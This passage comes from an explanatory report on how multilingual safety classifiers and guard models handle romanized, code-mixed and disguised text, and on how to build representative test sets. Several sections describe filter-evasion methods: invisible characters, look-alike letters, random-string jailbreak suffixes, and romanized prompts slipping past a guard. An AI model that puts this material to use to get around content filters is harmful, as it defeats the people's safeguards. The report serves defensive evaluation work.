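Facebook adopted Google's approach but trained its own detector on public Facebook posts whose encoding it already knew, reasoning that posts are shorter than web pages and have more slang, abbreviations and typos. Before a post reached the classifiers for hate speech and other violations, the system detected its encoding and converted any Zawgyi to Unicode. The classifiers then had only one encoding to learn, and reviewers could judge a post without knowing which encoding its author had used.

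To show a post to a reader, the system also had to know which encoding the reader's phone used. Facebook's app found this out by measuring the width of a test string. The string's code points merged into one character in one encoding and stayed separate in the other, so the width showed which font the phone had. If the post's encoding didn't match the phone's, the server converted the post.

Facebook reported several difficulties. Comments and messages were often too short for accurate detection. People also entered Burmese text in many places, including user names, video subtitles and private messages, and no single pipeline handled all of them, so any route that lacked the converter would still deliver Zawgyi. Converting text every time someone opened it would have taken too many resources. This last problem is smaller for moderation, because a classifier needs to read a post only once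 or a few times, however many people view it.

The company didn't publish its classifiers' miss rates before and after the change, so the benefit is unknown. The design makes sense because the two encodings differ so much, but it depends on the detector correctly identifying the encoding of abusive text, including the many insults that are short.

Some tools don't report this uncertainty. *Internationalization Functions*, from the documentation for the database query engine Presto, describes one function that labels text as Zawgyi or Unicode and another that converts it. These are convenient for searching old posts, but the first function returns only the label, so a developer can't tell a clear case from a guess or adjust the threshold.

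### Returning romanized messages to native script

Romanized text is usually easier to detect than Zawgyi but harder to convert. A Zawgyi converter applies fixed rules, but software that converts romanized Hindi has to recognize words that people spell inconsistently, such as *zaroori* and *jaruri* for ज़रूरी.

*Script Gap* tested whether this conversion helps models classify the messages to the Indian maternal health organization. GPT-4o converted the messages, then GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B labeled each one as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information. The researchers scored the results by weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is.

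| Original messages | Converted to | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native script | not converted | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script | English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Romanized | not converted | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized | English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized | native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting romanized messages back to native script raised the score by 4.2 points for GPT-4o and 7.5 for Qwen3-80B. Because the messages were otherwise the same, these gains are good evidence that the written form caused many of the errors. The comparison with messages originally written in native script is weaker evidence, because different people wrote those about different problems.

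GPT-4o's gain is more surprising, because the same model both converted the messages and classified them. It could evidently read many of the messages it had misclassified, yet it classified more accurately when it first wrote them out in their native script. Some of Qwen3-80B's gain may instead come from GPT-4o's better reading of romanized text, so a developer who used a weaker converter might see less improvement.

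Translation into English also helped with romanized messages, but less, raising scores by 3.0 and 6.6 points. It may have helped less because some meaning can be lost when a translator chooses English words. The native-script results suggest this, since both models already handled those messages fairly well and translation lowered their scores by 0.6 and 3.1 points. Converting the script keeps the writer's own words, if the converter recognizes them.

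The loss could matter more in moderation, where word choice often determines whether a post is abusive. Facebook's translation of *kalar* as "rainbow" is an extreme example. In the hate-speech studies, translating Bengali-script tweets into English made classifiers slightly worse, and using GPT-4o to translate romanized Bangla comments before classifying them made almost no difference. The health results therefore may not carry over to hate speech.

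### Better overall scores, more missed emergencies

The researchers then tried conversion as a practical fix. In a single request, they told the model to rewrite the message in clean native script, reason about it step by step and choose a label. They compared applying this procedure to every message with applying it only to messages that the model had first labeled "insufficient information".

The table shows the results for romanized messages. Emergency recall is the share of real emergencies that the model labeled as emergencies.

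| Model | Procedure applied to | Weighted F1 | Emergency recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | no messages | 75.9 | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | all messages | 77.7 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | uncertain messages only | 82.5 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | no messages | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-80B | all messages | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | uncertain messages only | 76.4 | 71.5% |

When GPT-4o converted every message, its overall score rose, but it missed 48.3% of emergencies instead of 35.7%. On romanized Kannada, its recall fell from 61.2% to 40.3%. Qwen3-80B's recall improved slightly on average but fell by 6.0 points on romanized Punjabi. Because harmful messages are also rare, a safety filter's overall score could improve in the same way while it missed more of them.

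The paper attributes GPT-4o's lost recall to normalization, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause because it combined conversion with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning alone seems to have had little effect, since in an earlier test on 500 messages GPT-4o's recall was 60% with it and 61% without it. But recall also fell, from 60.6% to 53.9%, on messages that were already in native script and needed only cleaning up. The rewriting may have removed details or signs of distress that made a message look urgent. The first experiment tested conversion on its own but reports only weighted F1, so it doesn't show whether conversion alone lowers recall.

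Selective conversion did better partly because the model's first "emergency" labels were final and the second pass could only add to them, so emergency recall could not fall. The second pass could have wrongly labeled harmless messages as emergencies, but the higher overall scores suggest that this didn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit.

A guard model could use the same design, keeping every "unsafe" label from the original text and converting only the messages it labels with low confidence. This would work less well if the guard labeled a romanized threat "safe" with a high probability, because the threat would never be converted.

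### Cost and errors passed to the classifier

Selective conversion also uses fewer tokens. GPT-4o sent only 24% of messages through the procedure and Qwen3-80B only 16%. *Script Gap* reports that this reduced output tokens by 76% and 85%, but these figures are close to the shares of messages that skipped the second pass. The paper's own token counts fell by 24% for GPT-4o, from 329,000 to 249,000, and by 52% for Qwen3-80B, from 668,000 to 319,000.

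Using a large language model to rewrite messages before a much smaller classifier classifies them may be too expensive for a platform that screens every comment. A dedicated transliteration program would cost less, but it might make more mistakes on unusual spellings and English words. For example, it could convert the English word *main* into the Hindi word for "I".

The classifier can't correct the converter's mistakes if it sees only the converted text. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages in native script, and the converter preserves the harmful meaning of 85% of romanized ones. If the classifier catches none of the others, the two together catch 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77%, of harmful romanized messages. That would be a large improvement if the classifier catches 40% of these messages without conversion, but slightly worse if it already catches 80%. Conversion is therefore most useful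 when a developer can't train the classifier on several written forms.

Classifying both the original and the converted text reduces the risk of missing harmful content, because either version can trigger an alarm. But either version can also cause a false alarm. If each had a false alarm rate of 2% and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be almost 4%. The errors would probably overlap, so the actual increase should be smaller.

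### Removing invisible characters

Filters also alter text to undo deliberate disguise. The obvious defense against invisible characters in banned words is to delete them all. But two of them, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner, are also used in ordinary text to control whether neighboring letters connect or combine.

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the Unicode Consortium's standard for detecting deceptive text, gives examples of words that need a joiner or non-joiner. In Persian, نامه‌ای means "a letter", but without the non-joiner after the fourth letter it becomes نامهای, "names of". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner. In Sinhala, the first word of ශ්‍රී ලංකා ("Sri Lanka") needs a joiner, and the standard calls its appearance without one unacceptable.

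Blocking these characters can exclude people. The user rathne reported on Wikimedia's bug tracker, in *Cannot create a username containing a Zero width joiner*, that Sinhala Wikipedia rejected usernames such as සසීන්ද්‍ර, which contains the joiner. The tracker lists the problem as open, with low priority.

Unicode's default security rules for identifiers have also restricted both characters since version 15.0, but the standard describes a narrower rule for systems that need to support these languages. It allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either character in certain consonant combinations, as in Malayalam and Sinhala. Neither condition applies inside an English word, so a filter could delete the invisible characters there and keep the ones in Persian and Sinhala.

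This rule doesn't stop people from disguising Persian words, because it allows a non-joiner between many pairs of letters. In Tamil, most sequences the rule permits look the same with or without the invisible character. A word-list filter could instead delete these characters from both the list and a temporary copy of the post. It would then treat the Persian words for "a letter" and "names of" as the same word, but that matters only if one of them is on the list.

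### Look-alike letters and mixed scripts

Unicode has a test for look-alikes, such as *paypal* with a Cyrillic *а* in place of a Latin one. The test removes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton are easy to confuse.

The Unicode Consortium says that developers should not use skeletons as a form of normalization. For example, the Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English word *cop*, so a classifier that read skeletons instead of the original text would confuse the two. Checking whether a string has any look-alike in another script is not enough either, because English words such as *scope* and *circle* have look-alikes in Cyrillic. The Consortium warns that this test will flag a large number of legitimate strings, but its standard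 gives no false alarm rate.

Another defense is to flag text that mixes scripts. The standard defines levels of strictness for identifiers, but these levels are poor at separating disguised text from everyday writing when applied to messages. The table ignores spaces, which identifiers don't normally allow.

| Text | Scripts | Strictest level it passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *yeh necessary hai* | Latin | ASCII-only |
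| यह necessary है | Devanagari and Latin | Moderately restrictive |
| купил iPhone ("bought an iPhone") | Cyrillic and Latin | Minimally restrictive |
| *pаypаl* with a Cyrillic *а* | Cyrillic and Latin | Minimally restrictive |

The Russian phrase and the disguised *paypal* get the same result. The mixed Hindi sentence passes a stricter level than they do, but it fails the next level up, "highly restrictive", which allows Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean but not alongside Devanagari. A filter set to that level would accept a Japanese message containing an English word but flag a Hindi message containing one.

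Checking each word separately would work better, because the Russian phrase changes script between words, while the disguised name changes script within a word. This check would still flag a writer who adds a Bangla ending directly to an English word, and it would miss a word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes. The filter could reduce false alarms further by acting only when the skeleton of a mixed-script word matches a banned word.

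Digits cause similar problems. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, so the standard includes a test for text that mixes number systems. That test makes sense for account names, but in a chat message a person might type a price in Bengali digits and then paste a phone number in Western ones.

### Rejecting text with high perplexity

Some automated attacks add strings of seemingly random characters to a prompt to make a chatbot comply. Language models predict these strings poorly, so a filter can reject text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Romanized text can also have high perplexity. In the Sinhala test, Pythia-410M's perplexity was about 480 times as high on romanized text as on native script, so even a threshold 100 times the native-script figure would be far below the romanized figure.

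The tokenizer greatly inflates that gap, and the filter uses the inflated number, so it could reject an ordinary question for reasons that have little to do with its content.

Raising the threshold for everyone would let more attack strings through in languages whose ordinary text scores low. A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each written form, such as the score that 99% of harmless messages in that form stay below. The filter would then flag about 1% of harmless messages in each form, provided that it identified the form correctly and the sample used to set the threshold resembled real messages. A sample romanized by a program would have more regular spelling than people use, so a threshold based on it would probably be too low.

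## Drawing test sets from the way people write

Programs that romanize text spell more regularly than people do, so a test on their output can overstate how well a guard or a converter would work in use. *Script Gap*, the study of messages sent to an Indian maternal health organization, gives the best evidence because it tested models on both real messages and machine-made ones.

### How many messages were romanized

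The researchers had about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations from a fixed period. They drew 3,153 messages from them, 321 in English and the rest in six other languages:

| Language | Native script | Romanized | Share romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 158 | 702 | 82% |
| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 129 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 253 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 253 | 165 | 39% |

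The paper's text gives the Hindi share as 83%, and Sharma and colleagues repeat that figure, but 702 out of 860 is 82%. The Telugu figure of 73% matches the counts.

The sampling method could have shifted these shares by more than one point. The researchers used a stratified sample, dividing the messages into groups by language and length and drawing some from each. Only the division by length can distort the share within a language. Suppose that 80% of Hindi messages are short, and that people romanize 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. The true share is then 84%, but a sample with equal numbers of short and long messages would show 75%. The paper gives no weights to correct for this. The shares are good evidence that most Hindi and Telugu users of this service write in Latin letters, but the exact percentages are less certain.

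The romanized share across all languages is less reliable, because it depends on how many messages the researchers took from each language. In the sample, it is 56%. *Script Gap* applies that percentage to the organization's 41 million patients, which gives 23 million people, and multiplies by an average performance penalty of 8.6% to get nearly 2 million extra errors. This assumes that romanized messages are as common in the organization's traffic as in the sample, and that the loss in score equals each person's chance of an extra error, so the result is only a rough illustration of scale.

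### The triage gap on real messages

The researchers had eight models triage messages by labeling each one as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. Every model had its lowest weighted F1 on romanized messages. For the five best models, the average drop from native script ranged from 1 to 8 points. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, lost nearly 7. The largest drop for any model in one language was 24 points, in Nepali. These models are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

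The pattern of errors is more informative than the overall score. The table averages four of the best models.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
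| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognized about two thirds of emergencies in either script. With romanized messages, they dismissed emergencies as routine less often and reported too little information more often. This may be safer if it leads to a follow-up question, but not if the message sits unread in a queue. Most of the drop in performance affected people with ordinary questions. For example, GPT-4o rejected a romanized Hindi question about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy as too vague, but handled a similar question in Marathi script.

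Pooling the languages hides part of the damage to emergencies. These are the shares of emergencies that GPT-4o recognized:

| Language | Native script | Romanized | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | −5.3 |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | +11.2 |
| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | +13.8 |
| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | −8.6 |
| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | −12.8 |
| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | −6.6 |
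| All messages pooled | 60.6% | 64.3% | +3.7 |

GPT-4o did worse on romanized messages than on native-script ones in four of the six languages, yet its pooled rate was 3.7 points higher on romanized messages. Kannada and Marathi, where it did worst in native script, make up 48% of the native-script messages but only 21% of the romanized ones. If all six languages counted equally, the rate would be 1.4 points lower on romanized messages. A tester who compares written forms without separating the languages can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

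Models also agreed with each other less on romanized text. Four top models all chose the same label for 66.5% of native-script messages but only 56.8% of romanized ones. In a check on 200 messages, two human annotators agreed on 87.9% of the native-script messages and 87.1% of the romanized ones, so the romanized messages were probably not much vaguer to a human reader.

The researchers then measured how stable one model's labels were by running Qwen3-32B on each message at five temperatures, settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. The flip rate, the share of messages whose label changed between temperatures, was higher for romanized text. *Script Gap* concludes that small spelling differences can change the outcome, but the experiment doesn't test that, because it varied only the temperature and not the spelling. It does show that the model's labels were less certain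 for romanized text. A direct test of spelling would compare *zaroori* with *jaruri* in the same message.

### What matched messages add

Different people wrote the native-script and romanized messages, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the script. To isolate it, the researchers took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions that physicians had already sorted by urgency. GPT-4o translated each prompt into the six languages, in both native script and Latin letters. Across five models, the average weighted F1 was 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions.

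This is fairly strong evidence that written form alone causes errors. The paper makes the stronger claim that each message is identical across scripts, but that depends on GPT-4o choosing the same words both times and on its spelling, which may be easier to read than people's.

A further test suggests that it is. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason about romanized messages in English, and GPT-5.1 judged from that reasoning whether Qwen had understood them. The table shows how many of Qwen's triage errors came from misreading the message.

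| Language | GPT-4o's romanized text | Real romanized messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| Punjabi | 18.0% | 53.4% |
| Marathi | 33.5% | 61.3% |
| Nepali | 38.5% | 65.6% |
| Kannada | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| Telugu | 69.1% | 73.9% |

In every language, misreading caused a larger share of the errors on real messages than on the machine-made set. The two sets also differ in subject and in how their labels are defined, and the Nepali figure for real messages rests on only 32 errors. Even so, someone who had only the machine-made set would conclude that Qwen3-32B usually understood the romanized Punjabi it mislabeled, when it misread more than half of the real Punjabi messages it mislabeled.

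Matched messages are still useful for telling whether a model misread a message or misjudged it. When the researchers kept only the HealthBench pairs that the model had understood in both scripts, its weighted F1 was 74.8% in native script and 70.9% in Latin letters. The change from native script to Latin letters ranged from a gain of 0.8 points in Punjabi to a loss of 11.2 in Kannada. Real messages don't allow this comparison because they have no counterpart in the other script.

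Triage is a safety decision, since a wrong label can delay urgent care, but it differs from detecting harm. The mothers were not asking for anything a chatbot should refuse. *Script Gap* therefore shows that models apply a set of rules less reliably to romanized text, but it does not measure how many harmful requests a guard would miss.

### Why attack suites can't replace everyday text

Developers often test robustness with attack suites, which are collections of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. *BabelSafe* (2026), a paper introducing another safety benchmark, lists multilingual sets including MultiJail and Code-Switching Red-Teaming, which has 315 items that mix languages. Both contain unusual text, but neither measures how a guard handles what its users write.

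People who build an attack suite look for the worst input. If they try 50 disguises and keep the five that work, a guard's failure rate on those five can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. The suite also gives a trick that one person has used the same weight as a spelling that millions of people use every day.

Most such suites also have no harmless text in the same form as their attacks. A guard that blocked every romanized message would get a perfect score on a set of romanized attacks, and the test would record none of its false alarms. Any test of a written form needs harmless messages in that form, including some on sensitive subjects. *BanglaVeilGuard* is unusual in having harmless prompts in all six of its forms.

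Attack suites are still worth running separately, because attackers don't choose written forms in proportion to their popularity. IndicGuard missed 62.9% of unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla. Someone who tried every request in Bangla script, code-mixed text and Latin letters would get at least 62.9% of them past the classifier, even if hardly anyone else used Latin letters. Random samples also contain few deliberate disguises, such as Cyrillic look-alikes in a banned word. Combining the two scores would hide both results.

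### A sampling procedure

A test set that represents everyday writing can be built in eight steps:

1. Define the user population. For a health service this might be mothers in six Indian states who write on WhatsApp, not everyone who speaks their languages.
2. Estimate how much of their text is in each written form, and correct for the detector's mistakes.
3. Divide the text by language, written form and channel (such as comments, captions and chatbot prompts), and sample at random within each group.
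4. Take extra items from rare forms, and weight the results afterward.
5. Have speakers type further prompts, both harmful and harmless, as they normally would.
6. Add versions of each item in the other written forms.
7. Have at least two people who regularly read that form label each item without seeing each other's answers.
8. Repeat the count and replace part of the set as habits change.

An output monitor needs its own test sample, because chatbots don't always answer in the language or script of the question. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by several governments in which one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model also answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A test set of only romanized Telugu answers would not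 represent the answers that model's monitor has to classify.

### Estimating the share of each form

Published estimates are a poor substitute for counting, because a figure from one platform and year may not fit another. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93.17% of their social media posts in Latin script and 2.93% in Devanagari. It also cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share preferring mixed Hindi and English rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. These figures and the 82% from WhatsApp cover different people, channels and definitions, so they don't form a trend.

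Checking for Devanagari letters is easy, but telling romanized Hindi from English or Urdu requires a language identifier, which makes mistakes. A simple formula corrects the count:

True share = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here q is the share of messages that the detector labels romanized Hindi, s is the share of real romanized Hindi that it recognizes, and f is the share of everything else that it wrongly labels romanized Hindi. Suppose s is 80% and f is 2%. If the detector labels 41% of messages as romanized Hindi, the true share is (0.41 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or 50%. Without the correction, the test set would contain too little romanized Hindi, and the missing messages would be the ones with the least familiar spellings.

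A developer should measure s and f on a hand-labeled sample of the same traffic, because detectors do much better on clean text. To solve for the shares of several forms at once, the developer needs a table of how often the detector mistakes each form for each of the others. Without a detector, two readers can estimate any common form's share to within about three percentage points by sorting 1,000 random messages by hand.

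Language mixing is especially hard to measure when both languages are in Latin letters. *IndicTalk* (2026) introduces a corpus of about 1.33 million artificial code-mixed conversations in nine Indian languages. A measure of how often the language switches averaged 0.438 in the native-script versions and 0.311 in the romanized ones. *IndicTalk* attributes the difference to automatic language identification, which becomes less reliable when both languages share an alphabet. Some of the difference could be real, because the two versions don't contain the same number of conversations. A developer who trusted the lower figure would probably include too little mixing in a test set.

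### How many items each form needs

A random sample gives very little information about rare forms. For a miss rate p measured on n unsafe items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a form makes up 2% of 1,000 unsafe items, the test set has only 20 examples of it. If the guard misses half of those, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 20), or about 22 points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

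| Unsafe items in the form | Margin at a 50% miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 22 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 385 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

To get 385 items in a form that makes up 2% of unsafe items, a developer would need a random sample of 19,250. Sampling each form separately would require only 385 from that form. To measure false alarm rates, the developer would do a similar calculation for harmless items, and would need a larger sample to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%.

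The formula works badly for small samples and for miss rates near 0% or 100%. If a guard misses none of 20 items, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the guard could never miss. The Wilson interval avoids this and, for the same result, runs from 0% to about 16%.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing decisions rather than safety, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. Its code-mixed test has 156 items, of which 51 are in Arabizi. One multilingual system got 73% of the Arabizi items right, which matches 37 out of 51. The Wilson interval is about 59% to 83%, so the result shows little more than that the system was right over half the time.

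*PolyRoute* also shows why results for different forms should be kept separate, since a high score on code-mixed text is no evidence that a system can read the language in its own script. The multilingual system was 16.1 points more accurate than an English one on native-script text but 5.1 points less accurate on the code-mixed items, though the second gap was small enough to be chance. A clearer example is a version of the English system with further training, which scored 96.2% on the code-mixed items and only 73.6% in native script.

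### Having people type the prompts

Dakshina, a dataset covering 12 South Asian languages, is the best documented example to follow for collecting romanized text from people. Roark and colleagues showed native speakers about 10,000 Wikipedia sentences per language and asked them to write each one as they would in Latin script, with no guidance on spelling. Other annotators then converted these versions back to native script without seeing the originals.

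On average, 5.4% of the characters in the reconstructed text differed from the original, ranging from 4.0% in Tamil to 8.4% in Sindhi. Some of these differences were harmless, such as a period instead of the Hindi sentence mark. This round trip is a good check that readers can understand the romanized text, but a developer who deleted every sentence that failed it would remove the spellings most likely to confuse a classifier. Roark and colleagues published the results alongside the sentences, so users can decide which ones to exclude.

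Annotators who copy from native script can follow its spelling more closely than they would in their own writing. One of the Hindi examples, *Jabki yah Jainon se km hai*, may show this. The word *yah* follows the letters of यह, whereas many people writing from scratch would type *ye* or *yeh*. The annotator did drop the vowel in *km*, for कम ("less"), as people often do in messages and a simple conversion program would not. Wikipedia sentences are also more formal than most of what people romanize.

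For a safety test, researchers could give speakers a situation instead of a sentence. They might have speakers ask a chatbot how to get into a neighbor's email account, or how to get back into their own. The speakers would type on their own phones, with their usual keyboard and autocorrect, and choose the script themselves. Afterward, each could write the same request in another form. This gives natural text and a matched version from the same person, though the second version may be less spontaneous.

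A developer can also start with real romanized messages and have a native reader rewrite each one in native script, keeping its words and any factual errors. McNemar's test can then compare the classifier's results on the two versions. This method preserves the spelling that people actually used, which is the hardest part for a program to generate.

Software is good enough for some conversions. Converting Unicode Burmese to Zawgyi follows fixed rules, although a converter will produce only one of the character orders that people type. Machine romanization is also much better than none, and Kabir and colleagues could hardly have produced their whole corpus by hand. Where money is short, having people convert a few hundred of the same prompts would show whether the machine versions give misleading results.

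### Finding what the filter missed

Posts that a filter has already caught are the worst source of test data for finding that filter's blind spots, though they are the easiest real harmful text to collect. If the filter misses a romanized slur, posts containing the slur are never collected, and the filter's measured miss rate on a test set drawn from the caught posts will be near zero. Training on the same posts repeats the problem in the next version. User reports fill some gaps, but only for posts that somebody saw and reported.

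Reviewing a random sample of posts corrects this, because a post's chance of selection doesn't depend on any classifier. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took all the tweets from one day in September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labeled each of the 240,000 tweets.

They then tested public hate-speech classifiers by average precision, which summarizes how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above the rest. The classifiers averaged 87.2% on a set of purpose-written test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful. A classifier that ranked posts by chance would score about 0.7% on them but much higher on a set with more hate. Still, even the best classifiers could not get both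 precision and recall above 50% in any language or country, and they often ranked merely offensive tweets as hateful.

Because so few tweets are hateful, reviewers need a large random sample to find enough of them. At a share of 0.7%, 20,000 tweets contain about 140 hateful ones, and finding 385 would mean reviewing 55,000. In Kenya, where the share was 0.2%, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 40.

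A cheaper design reviews what the filter flagged and a random sample of what it passed. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 5,000 of those are unsafe. They then read 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages and find 20 unsafe ones, or 0.2%. That implies about 1,980 missed messages in total:

Miss rate = 1,980 ÷ (5,000 + 1,980) ≈ 28%

The estimate depends on only 20 finds, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 38%. This is imprecise, but much better than a test on flagged messages alone. Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more unflagged messages in forms the filter handles badly, as long as they weight the results by each form's share.

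The sample must also be drawn before posts are filtered by language. Tonneau and colleagues selected tweets by language first, so a romanized Arabic tweet that was labeled as another language would be missing from their Arabic set. They don't report results by script. To include mislabeled posts, a platform could sample from all posts in a country and have people sort them by language.

### Protecting the people who wrote the text

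Everyday text is both useful for testing and sensitive because it is unguarded. *Script Gap* used de-identified messages from the health organization's pilot studies. Roark and colleagues avoided the issue by using Wikipedia, but noted that most romanized text is personal communication and so is not generally available.

Removing names is harder in nonstandard text. Software that finds names in Devanagari may miss the same names in Latin letters, for the same reasons that classifiers miss slurs, so someone who can read the text as written should check the result. A rare dialect and a mention of a small town can together identify a writer even without a name. Replacing names, places and dates but leaving all other text as it was spelled preserves most of what a test needs.

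Developers can also collect less data, because they need only counts to estimate the share of each form, and software can produce those without storing the messages. For private conversations, volunteers can donate messages or type new prompts. A company can keep its real messages in a restricted internal set with a deletion date and publish only the typed prompts. The published set will be somewhat less natural, and the company can check how much that matters by comparing a classifier's scores on the two sets.

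### Reporting the results

Suppose 30% of a service's unsafe prompts are in Bangla script, 20% are code-mixed and 50% are romanized. With the miss rates that Kabir and colleagues measured for IndicGuard, the average is:

| Written form | Share of unsafe prompts | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangla script | 30% | 30.3% | 9.09 |
| Code-mixed | 20% | 32.3% | 6.46 |
| Romanized | 50% | 62.9% | 31.45 |
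| Weighted average | 100% | | 47.0% |

A test in Bangla script alone would report 30.3%, far below the 47.0% that the service would experience.

The average miss rate should be weighted by each form's share of unsafe text, and the average false alarm rate by its share of safe text. Developers usually know only each form's share of all traffic, which is good enough if people write harmful and harmless messages in the same mix of forms. If 70% of the unsafe prompts were romanized and the rest were split evenly among the other forms, the average miss rate would be 53.4%.

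The average can also change because the mix of prompts changes, even if the guard stays the same. If native script rose to 50% of unsafe prompts and romanized text fell to 30%, IndicGuard's average miss rate would drop to 40.5%, and a developer watching only that number might wrongly credit the last update. Reports should therefore give the result for each form, then the worst form and the weighted average. The average describes the service as a whole, and the worst form shows who is least protected and what an attacker would choose.

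Every row should include the false alarm rate beside the miss rate, because romanization improved one of IndicGuard's rates and worsened the other. Each row should also include the number of items and how people or software produced them.

### What current benchmarks sample

Few multilingual safety benchmarks sample the different ways people write a language. Kabir and colleagues compare their corpus with ten other safety resources. Eight of the ten include Bangla in its native script, two include code-mixed Bangla (OffMix-3L and *BanglaVeilGuard*), and only *BanglaVeilGuard* includes romanized Bangla. Its romanized prompts were made with fixed rules and its code-mixed prompts by replacing Bangla nouns with English ones, so neither set shows how people spell Bangla or mix it with English. The comparison omits collections of real romanized posts, such as the hate-speech datasets, which contain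 few requests to chatbots.

Papers usually describe a benchmark by its size and number of languages. *BabelSafe* summarizes six earlier datasets this way, including PolyGuardPrompts (29,000 items in 17 languages), XSafety (28,000 in 10) and RTP-LX (28 languages). Only Code-Switching Red-Teaming, the attack suite, varies the mixture of languages within a prompt. LinguaSafe, from 2025, comes closer to natural writing because it combines translated and culturally adapted prompts with some that speakers wrote from scratch. But Zhang and colleagues point out that only a fraction of its prompts were written from scratch, and that these have no matched versions in other languages.

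Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built Singapore's RabakBench, described in *Lost in Localization*, from unsafe content collected from the web. They used language models to generate further examples from it and translated the results, with people checking the translations. The benchmark has more than 5,000 examples in Singlish (Singapore's informal English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and the 13 guards they tested did significantly worse on it. Its Singlish is probably close to what people type. The examples in the other languages are a weaker guide to how people in Singapore write them, because they are translations.

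The government joint test covered ten languages, with teams from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, mostly from English, and native speakers checked the translations. The design made it possible to compare languages, but, as Vij and colleagues acknowledge, it used only one written form for most of them. Cantonese has no standard spelling and people write it in either traditional or simplified characters, but the test used only traditional ones, in the Hong Kong style. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, although the report notes that people might chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

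The translation rules also produced mixed text that few people would write. Translators left personal names in Latin letters and kept technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent. The Farsi team called this mixing a significant challenge and could not tell how much it had affected the answers. The rules may therefore have made some prompts harder for the models.

The report notes that people writing Telugu online often mix Telugu script with Latin letters or Devanagari. However, its test used translated prompts, and the report describes no romanized version. Only 27% of the Telugu messages in the *Script Gap* sample were in Telugu script.
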